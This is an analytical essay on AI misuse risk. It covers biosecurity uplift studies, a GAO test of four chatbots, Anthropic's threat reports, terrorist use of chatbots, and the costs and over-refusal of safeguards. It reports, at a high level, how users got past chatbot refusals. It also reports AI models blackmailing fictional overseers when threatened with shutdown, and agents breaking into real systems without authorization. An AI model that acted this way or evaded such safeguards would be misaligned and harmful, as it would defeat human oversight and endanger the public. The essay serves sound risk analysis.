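Amodei thinks most objections to his fears about biology underestimate how quickly AI improves, and he says sceptics have retreated from one objection to another. In 2023 they told Anthropic that all the necessary information was on Google. He replies that this was never true, because anyone can look up the genomes of dangerous organisms, but certain key steps and much of the practical know-how can't be found that way. He says that by the end of 2023, models were clearly providing information on some steps that Google could not.

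*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the sceptics more support. It reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models substantially increased threat-related capability beyond what people could already do with the internet. Both accounts could be right, because a model may supply one missing fact but make too little overall difference for a study to detect, especially if the user still fails at a later step.

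According to Amodei, sceptics then objected that models offered theoretical information but could not help anyone through the whole process of acquiring a weapon. He answers with Anthropic's finding of a possible doubling or tripling. This only partly answers the objection, because improvement in several areas does not show that anyone could complete the whole process. Amodei himself says only that models were likely approaching that point.

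The laboratory trial came out a month after Amodei's essay and gave the sceptics better evidence. About 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the three central tasks, even in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed. Amodei could fairly reply that the models used in the trial were already out of date, and that he would have predicted Anthropic's later judgement on Claude Opus 5.5.

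Others argue that society can stop biological weapons by means unrelated to AI, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to check customers' orders. Amodei supports mandatory checks but points out that the United States did not require them when he wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He sees these checks as a complement to safeguards on AI models.

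The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If an attack requires both skill and materials, a reliable check on materials would greatly reduce the harm that better AI advice could do. But judging by the MIT study, the checks that a sceptic would be relying on hardly existed.

Each of the sceptics' successive objections concerned the models of its time and could have been correct then, so the changes don't show that the current objection is wrong. This history is still a reason not to treat the limits of one generation of models as permanent, including those seen in the mid-2025 trial. The people who expected large effects also have a poor record. Forecasters thought that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, about five times the share that did.

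### Cyberattack

Hackers do nearly all their work on a computer, so the gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out by hand matters much less than in biology, and AI may therefore provide more uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) estimates uplift in seven of nine attack scenarios, but the researchers warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

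The warning matters because these are estimates from a model of attacks, not measurements of what attackers achieved with and without AI. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Two of the nine scenarios did not show uplift, which suggests that an attacker's gain depends on the kind of attack, so an average across all nine could be a poor guide to any of them.

Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become the main way people attack computer systems, but he worries about them less than about biological attacks. He considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people, and thinks there is at least some hope that defenders using AI could keep pace with attackers. Uplift is easiest to believe in for cyberattacks, but high uplift there doesn't by itself make catastrophic misuse likely. Uplift for biological attacks could also be large, even though such attacks are rare.

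### A test without a baseline

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four popular chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring to plan attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* gives the versions as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. Two chatbots received a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two received one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

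All four chatbots had safeguards that reacted to the investigators' requests, for example by refusing them or removing information. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO wrote that the plans could have caused grave harm to the country if its investigators had been malicious actors.

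This establishes that the safeguards on four widely used products could fail against a determined user, since one success with each product is enough to show that failure was possible. The test also shows why a high refusal rate can be misleading. The investigators got what they were after even though, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, one company's review of more than 300 of GAO's prompts found that a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful.

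GAO's investigation does not establish how much the chatbots added. According to FedScoop, Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline without an AI model, and so no measure of uplift. The objection is correct, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. GAO says the information was not new. People planned bombings long before chatbots, and nobody knows how good a plan the investigators would have produced in the same time with a search engine.

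GAO's one claim about what the chatbots added is that they assembled the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours but had no comparison group of investigators working without AI. The claimed time saving may well be real, but the test did not measure it. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

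It is also hard to tell how much of each plan came from a chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. An amateur might have accepted advice that a professional investigator would have corrected. IBTimes UK mentions several mistakes in the chatbots' answers, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

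None of this shows that the uplift was small. If chatbots reduce weeks of planning to an afternoon, more people might attempt an attack, especially those who lack the patience for a long project, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A test that measured only whether a plan worked would miss this effect.

Newer models may also behave differently. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses through GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that nobody had independently verified the result in GAO's report. Even if OpenAI is right, better refusals on those requests would not show what a user could get by rewording them, since the investigators were also refused at first.

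Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation, said that unless Congress acted it was "a question of when – not if" a bad actor would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. It is quite reasonable to predict that some attacker will use a chatbot while planning an attack, and the GAO test supports this by showing that a chatbot can provide relevant help. But that prediction would come true even if the attacker could have done the same with library books. To find out whether AI makes a major attack more likely, GAO would have to give the same scenario to several teams with chatbots and several without, record how long each took, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which team had written them.

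## What malicious actors have done with AI so far

"Misuse is certain" can mean that attackers exist, that they use AI, that AI-assisted harm occurs, or that AI-assisted catastrophe occurs. Public evidence now establishes the first three, but nobody has documented a catastrophe. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has studied terrorists' use of AI in the field, writes in Homeland Security News Wire that the known terrorist cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks.

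It is harder to say how much harm AI has added, because almost nobody has been able to compare a real attack with what the same attacker would have done without AI. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from just two sources, Juelich's interviews in Nigeria and Anthropic's investigations of its own users.

### Boko Haram

In summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews and spoke to people from both rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. Some had been commanders.

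They said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones, make bombs more powerful, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and provided laptops. Each faction also set up a specialist unit to question the chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions to commanders or unit members, who sent back the answers. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to get round the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts.

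These interviews are good evidence that a terrorist organisation uses AI routinely. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, and they described mundane arrangements, such as managing paid subscriptions, that someone trying to impress an interviewer would be unlikely to make up.

The evidence of uplift is weaker. One former fighter recalled an attack in which his side sent 200 men and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, they learned that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. But they might have drawn the same conclusion from losing 60 men. Others said their bombs had become more powerful after they consulted AI. Juelich notes that the group learned about AI through the same channels jihadist groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so the bomb-makers may have been getting better advice from people at the same time.

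According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, a faction aligned with Islamic State used advice from AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Interviews held months or years after the events could not easily settle either question. People remember a striking success better than a useless answer, and they may credit a chatbot with something a comrade worked out. Former members may also exaggerate the group's sophistication or play down their own part in it.

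The 27 people who agreed to talk were not a random sample, and former members can't say what the group does with the newest models. Other researchers will also find it hard to check the results. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says people are generally reluctant to talk about this, and that she could do the interviews only because she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

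Some interviewees said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI "remains conventional". Her study therefore supports the claim that terrorists use AI and, if the accounts of stronger bombs are accurate, that AI has added to the harm they do, but it does not show that they are close to causing a catastrophe.

### Break-ins, theft and deception

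Harm is easier to document when attackers break into computers, because investigators can count the victims and the stolen records. Anthropic's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives each group a code beginning with GTG.

Anthropic learned of an earlier campaign, GTG-1002, in September 2025. The company said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible (Fortune, 2025). The attackers pursued targets including government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). The security firm Check Point Research described a separate attack on the Mexican government, which The Straits Times' *How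 runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* summarises.

| Attacker | Reported harm | Evidence that AI made a difference | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, attributed to the Chinese state | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | AI carried out attacks as well as advising on them | Anthropic, reported by Fortune and Qasim |
| Attacker on nine Mexican government agencies | About 400 million records compromised | The attacker set tasks and left AI to work out the steps | Check Point Research, reported by The Straits Times |
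| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 targets; student and citizen records taken | AI searched for software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month | Anthropic |
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 targets; over 300,000 national identity records stolen | AI rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it | Anthropic |
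| GTG-50029, one French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached; data on party donors and members stolen | One person ran the campaign and built a search engine for the stolen data | Anthropic |

These cases show beyond reasonable doubt that AI-assisted harm occurs, but the totals can overstate how many organisations and people were affected. GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes successful intrusions or data theft at only three: an education-technology company, a retailer and a government agency in Southeast Asia. The 400 million Mexican records are about three times the country's population, so many people must appear in several of the tax, vehicle, patient and electoral files.

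Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators can observe only the attack with AI, so they have to compare it with what they know similar attacks used to require. Their conclusion that AI helped is still believable, particularly for GTG-50029, since one person would have struggled to attack 42 organisations and build a search engine for tens of millions of records by hand. But nobody has produced a ratio for these attacks like the ones from the laboratory trials.

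AI seems mainly to have made attacks less work. Anthropic says no operation depended on a technique new to defenders, and that attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. If one attacker can now handle dozens of victims at once, AI has increased the number of attempts more than the damage from each one.

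In April 2026, Anthropic discovered a fraud in which a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps where most of the attractive strangers were personas played by Claude. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people, who paid for the conversations and believed they were talking to humans. The studio hired real people for the video calls. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, which would have taken more than 300 people writing 500 messages a day each.

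Producing more content with AI does not always do more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 political articles in some 20 languages. Most of those Anthropic identified attracted little response from real readers. The agency certainly misused AI, but it may have had almost no effect on public opinion.

### The rocket builders in Yemen

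Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Juelich identifies its members as Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the area, but Anthropic does not name the group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of software engineers to write the software that steers a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions.

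The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service. So a malicious actor clearly used AI here, but this is not yet a case of harm.

The case is also plausible evidence of uplift, since the group gave Claude work that engineers would otherwise have done. But Anthropic says the weapons developers it caught already had the hardware and knew how to use it. A failed test can't show whether Claude saved this group months or only the cost of a few programmers.

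### Five biological cases

The biology cases in Anthropic's report come closest to the kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, but malice is also hardest to establish in those cases.

The first case concerned a grant application for research into making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the requests to Claude, and the company then found that they had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to the model. The platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

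In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help mainly clerical. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The work focused on weakening a virus, and the classifiers did not block it. The remaining two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the safeguards did little to stop them.

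Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. All five cases involved evading Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude, but that isn't the same as planning an attack, so none is an established case of misuse.

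A scientist's good intentions don't rule out harmful use of their research. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. But suspicion can also be too broad. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

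The cases provide little evidence that AI helped anyone get closer to a weapon. A scientist who drafts a grant application in an hour saves a good deal of work but still has to do the experiments. Anthropic itself does not present the cases as evidence that a Claude-assisted biological threat is imminent.

### How cases come to light

All of this evidence depends on somebody noticing the misuse and deciding to make it public. The resulting biases run in different directions.

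The known cases of AI misuse are fewer than the real ones because developers can monitor only their own users. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. In one of its cases, a consultant used Claude to help build a telephone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not see or stop what the agency did next.

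The count also misses attackers who hide successfully, so the known cases make attackers look less capable than they are. Anthropic says that people who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 covers only people it caught. Skilled attackers might gain more from AI than clumsy ones because they can spot its mistakes. If so, public cases will understate how much AI can help attackers.

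Published cases tend to make typical misuse look more harmful than it is. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and that they "aren't typical misuse". The company also benefits from showing that its models are powerful and that its investigators catch people. An interest in hiding its failures would instead lead it to understate the harm. Anthropic does admit some failures, such as helping Iranian security units build surveillance tools, but outsiders can't know what it left out.

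Police and journalists probably overstate AI's part in the attacks they describe. A murderer's conversation with a chatbot is more likely to make headlines than his search history or a borrowed manual. Repeated coverage also makes AI's part seem larger. Many news outlets covered the Boko Haram study, but all of their reports rest on the same 27 people.

These biases mean that attackers use AI more than the public record shows. They also make the published cases a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers, because the missing cases may not resemble the published ones.

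A catastrophe that killed a million people would be much harder to miss, because the deaths would be known even if nobody found the attacker's chatbot account. The main exception is disease, since a deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak, as Anthropic points out about chikungunya. The lack of any known AI-assisted catastrophe is therefore fairly reliable evidence that none has happened. But that evidence covers only a few years, and models were much weaker than today's for most of that time.

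### The argument about conventional attacks

The terrorist cases so far have mostly involved guns, bombs and planning. In September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that developers were neglecting conventional attacks. They have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with conventional ones. He considers a more effective conventional attack the most likely way for terrorists to use AI to kill. If he is right, safeguards aimed only at weapons of mass destruction would miss the deadly misuse that is closest to certain.

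Brobst argues that incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons attacks fail, and that better information can remedy both. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 killed) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the Islamic State attacks in Paris (130), and attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. He also imagines militants who capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate and use AI to translate the manual into their own language, which is very similar to what former Boko Haram members have described.

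Comparing the Oklahoma City and Boston bombings supports the argument only in part. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel, and the Boston bombers learned from an al-Qaeda magazine. This knowledge clearly mattered, but it was all available without AI. A chatbot might have made the Boston bombers more dangerous, or they might still have lacked the materials, space and patience for anything larger.

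Brobst also cites two attackers who acted alone. Police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack. It is unclear in both cases whether the attacker would have done less damage without a chatbot.

In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, said that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". Nair reported on the website LADbible that there was then only one known case of a chatbot conversation about planning an attack, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. That count left out the Las Vegas bombing, which had already happened.

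Documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to research by Broekaert and Webber cited in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Some increase was to be expected even if AI gave plotters no advantage, because as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more of the people planning attacks will use them too. The cases so far fit the prediction in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

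Brobst wants developers to keep guarding against the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction, but to treat conventional threats as similarly important. He wants them to hire specialists, work with the police to identify suspicious accounts, and strengthen safeguards around weapons manuals and replacement parts. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction, including new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Such safeguards are harder to design than he suggests, because soldiers, historians and collectors also translate weapons manuals, and a determined attacker can find another translator.

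The main reply to Brobst is that the most likely attacks may not account for most of the expected deaths. If terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons and AI raises that number by 5%, it adds 400 deaths a year. If a biological attack would kill a million people, AI would add as many expected deaths by raising the attack's annual probability by 1 in 2,500. For an attack that would kill ten million, an increase of 1 in 25,000 would be enough.

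Whether AI adds that much risk depends on uplift. In the earlier example of two attempted catastrophic attacks a decade, the additional expected deaths per decade were 800 on the lower estimate of uplift and 18,000 on the higher one, compared with 4,000 from conventional attacks. Conventional attacks are therefore the larger problem if the lower estimate is correct, as Brobst argues. If the higher estimate is correct, the developers are right to concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, even though conventional misuse is far more certain in both cases.

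## Whether safeguards can be wasted, and how misuse compares with misalignment

Safeguards against AI misuse can be wasted even when the attackers are real. People who say otherwise usually rely on the fact that attackers exist, but a homeowner in a street full of burglars can still waste money on a strong lock if the back window is open. Similarly, a safeguard on an AI model can be wasted if the model gives attackers no uplift, if they can get the same help elsewhere, if the safeguard does not hold, or if it constrains the wrong people.

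### Nothing to take away

If a model adds nothing to what an attacker could do with a search engine, blocking its answers prevents no harm. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models did not rule this out for beginners, though developers' own tests make it less likely for the newest models.

Developers can reduce this waste by narrowing what they block. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed them at extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only at help that went beyond what people could already do without language models. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

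### The same help elsewhere

A refusal also achieves little if the attacker can send the same request to another model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, and found that the gap had narrowed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by training it further or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses.

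A safeguard on a closed model may therefore only delay misuse of any particular ability, by nine months if open models take nine months to catch up. But the delay begins again with each new leading model, so an attacker who depends on open models always has only older abilities. This lag helps a good deal until those older abilities are enough for a catastrophe, and very little after that.

Some attackers would not need to download anything. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 15 plainly harmful biological requests to 19 models, five times each. Seven models refused every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) use the term "safeguard arbitrage" for exploiting such differences by questioning several models. *RefusalBench* measured whether models would answer,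 and a permissive model may give worse advice than a strict one. But as long as some models answer almost all such requests, refusals by stricter models protect only against misuse of abilities that the permissive models lack.

How much a restriction delays people depends on who they are. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that keeps a powerful AI system to itself while other people look for a substitute. Sophisticated attackers might steal a model, copy one by training on its answers, or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often lack those options. If a group's average wait for a substitute is w years, and its chance of finding one is the same at every moment, the probability that it still has none after t years is

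e^(−t/w).

The table uses Commey's baseline waiting times for attackers and defenders. For opportunists, who would misuse an easily available model but would not work to get one, it uses the limiting case in which they never find a substitute.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having none after one year | Chance of having none after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
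| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | No substitute | 100% | 100% |

After two years, withholding the model still holds back a sophisticated attacker in 15% of cases and a defender in 25%. These figures rest on assumed waiting times, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release their models. Harm from opportunists could outweigh the benefit to defenders, and nobody can recall a released model. Even removable safeguards may deter people who lack the skill or interest to remove them.

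Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with very few. Each policy comes out best for some combination of inputs, and how often each does so depends strongly on the ranges chosen for those inputs. Attackers exist in every version of this model, so their existence can't determine whether a restriction is worthwhile.

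Early access for defenders can also fail. It gives them a head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average and the developer gives them a six-month window (both figures are invented). If attackers wait 1.05 years on average for a substitute, the defenders finish in time in about 52% of cases. A one-year window raises this to 64%. No window could raise it above 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute before the defenders finish.

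### Safeguards that leak

Amodei writes that "all models can be jailbroken", which is why Anthropic uses classifiers as well as training its models to refuse. He has generally found them highly robust, even against sophisticated attempts to defeat them. But US government investigators got attack plans from four popular chatbots, which shows that safeguards in everyday products can still fail.

Safeguards can also miss hidden dangers. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 46 fictional research tasks, each concealing a biological hazard. For example, a task might ask for help producing a protein, and only the attached file would reveal that the protein was a toxin. The agents also received 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three attempts at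 every task.

The combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards and between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that stopped a request before the model had reasoned about it. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which appeared more often in the legitimate tasks.

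The team deliberately made this test hard by writing the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. Getting an agent to accept one task is also far from producing a weapon. Still, a filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary will stop careless attackers and honest virologists more reliably than careful attackers.

An imperfect safeguard can be useful if an attacker has to get past it many times. Suppose a project needs 20 separate answers, and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting all 20 is only about 1% (0.8²⁰). A trick that defeated the safeguard every time would raise this to 100%. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker get dangerous help with many steps of a project, and does not claim to stop every narrower trick. In practice attackers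 can try again, so their chance of success is higher than 1%, but each new attempt gives the developer another chance to notice them.

### Powerful people with permission

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two dangers that are both called misuse. In the first, weak actors gain the ability to do far more harm, as when terrorists get help with a biological weapon. In the second, people who are already powerful gain much more power over everyone else. For example, a president might use AI to become a dictator, or the head of an AI company might try to take control of a country.

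Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a reasonable defence against terrorists. It does much less against the head of the company, who can order staff to remove the refusals, or against a government that seizes the system. Good computer security helps against thieves, but these people would have full authorization. Shlegeris therefore favours other measures, such as protection against insiders and enough transparency that a small group cannot act in secret.

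Amodei also thinks people should worry about powerful actors, "likely substantially more so" than about individuals and small groups that want to cause destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, by implication including his own. If he is right, a developer could spend its whole misuse budget on stopping terrorists and do almost nothing about the larger danger.

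Refusals may still hinder a company head a little, because he would need a version of the model without them. The company could require several people to approve access to that version, but that rule would help only if he couldn't abolish it.

We can be at least as sure that powerful malicious actors exist as that terrorists do, but a chatbot's refusals are least useful against the powerful actors. We therefore can't infer much about the value of a defence from the certainty that attackers exist.

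### What safeguards cost

Amodei says classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of inference (running a model to answer requests) on some of Anthropic's models. If a model cost $1 billion a year to run, that would be close to $50 million. This is a serious expense for a company whose competitors may not pay it, and Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money.

A $50 million classifier can be worth its cost if the catastrophe it might prevent is large enough. If we value each life at $10 million, an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, so the classifier would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of such an attack by 1 in 200,000. This is a strong argument for classifiers, but a classifier might not achieve even that small a reduction, and the calculation leaves out what honest users lose.

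Honest users can lose a lot from refusals. One legitimate task that Wintermute and colleagues used was designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. A scientist may be able to rephrase a question that a chatbot refuses, but one refusal can make an AI agent fail an entire multi-step task. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals have "a real cost to legitimate research". Some of that research may lead to vaccines or treatments, in which case the safeguard delays a defence against the harm it is meant to prevent.

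Refusing more requests also does not always provide more protection. The main part of the test by Weidener and colleagues used 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Each set repeated the same task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates on identical requests ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

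Weidener and colleagues tested whether models could tell sensitive requests from harmless ones by subtracting the share of harmless requests a model refused from the share of the most sensitive ones it refused. A model that refuses 90% of sensitive requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8, while one that refuses 95% of both scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting sensitive requests.

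The score measures discrimination between requests, which is not quite the same as safety, because even the most sensitive requests in this part of the test had a legitimate research purpose. Both teams also work for private companies that may want fewer refusals. Still, their results make it hard to treat a high refusal rate as proof that a safeguard does more good than harm.

Marshall and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think developers can avoid much of this cost by being more selective. They divide biological knowledge into three groups. Models would withhold the most dangerous material from general users, give verified scientists access to sensitive research methods, and answer harmless questions for everybody. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biology belongs in the most dangerous group. If so, much of the present cost comes from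 badly aimed safeguards, and better ones could be stricter while causing less nuisance.

### Acting before the proof

Defenders of misuse safeguards have two good replies. The first is that safeguards can reduce lesser harms even if no catastrophe was coming. A team that monitors accounts for bioterrorists may never find one, but it may catch fraudsters, hackers and people building weapons, as Anthropic's investigators have done. This benefit depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's special protections for Claude Opus 4 covered only the most dangerous classes of weapon, so they are unlikely to reduce fraud.

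A developer can be right to install a safeguard before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model required them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor in important tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. Acting early also let the company develop and test its defences before it depended on them, and it could still relax them if later tests were reassuring.

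OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in 2025. According to Marshall and colleagues, it still put GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability.

These decisions were reasonable, but they don't show that the protections could not be wasted. "Wasted" can mean that a safeguard did nothing, or that paying for it was a mistake. A family that buys a fire extinguisher and never has a fire gets no use from it, but buying it was probably sensible.

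Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives attackers dangerous uplift, and that the expected damage would then be $1 billion. A $20 million safeguard would prevent half of that damage. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $50 million, so it is worth buying, even though there is a 90% chance that it prevents nothing. If the chance of dangerous uplift is only 1%, the expected benefit falls to $5 million and the safeguard is not worth its cost, even though the same attackers exist in both cases.

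Precaution is therefore a much better argument for misuse safeguards than certainty, but it also applies to misalignment. If a developer should prepare for uplift that it cannot rule out, there is no obvious reason for it to wait for proof of catastrophe before preparing for misalignment.

### Whether misalignment is less certain

In January 2026 Amodei wrote, "We do not know for sure whether autonomy risks will be a serious problem". He uses "autonomy risks" to mean the danger that AI systems will act on their own against people's wishes. He rejects the claim that this danger is inevitable, and also the claim that training systems to obey makes it impossible. He said a credible risk was enough to justify "quite significant costs" for his own company, though he was more cautious about imposing them on others by law.

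Much of Amodei's evidence came from experiments. When researchers told Claude that it was going to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the decision, and models from other leading developers often did the same. Some critics called such experiments artificial because the researchers had set up situations that strongly encouraged the bad behaviour. Amodei replied that ordinary training might contain similar situations that nobody had noticed.

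Later in 2026, AI agents accessed real computer systems without authorization, in several cases while their developers were testing or training them. Some of the systems belonged to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents were misalignment in the broad sense, so it is no longer reasonable to say that attackers exist but misaligned behaviour may never appear.

Under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, an agent that believed a real company's server was part of an exercise would be mistaken rather than misaligned. The distinction affects the remedy, because labelling tests more clearly might prevent such a mistake but would not stop an agent that knew the server was real.

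By the same standard that critics apply to misuse, these incidents do not prove that a catastrophe will happen. A scam email written by a chatbot does not show that someone will engineer a plague. Likewise, an agent's breaking into a server to complete a task does not show that it would try to take power from people, or that it could succeed while they were trying to stop it.

The evidence of hostile aims is clearer for misuse. Some terrorists plainly want to kill people, whereas a break-in during a test is weak evidence of what an AI system would do with more power. But it is easier to show that AI was responsible in cases of misalignment, because some AI-assisted crimes would have happened without AI, while a break-in that an AI agent began on its own would not have. Any claim that either risk will lead to a catastrophe is still a forecast.

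### Comparing the two in numbers

A simple comparison shows how little certainty about attackers contributes to the choice between the two problems. Suppose it is certain that attackers exist, that there is a 10% chance that AI will give them enough uplift to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would prevent the catastrophe 30% of the time. The chance that the safeguards avert a catastrophe is

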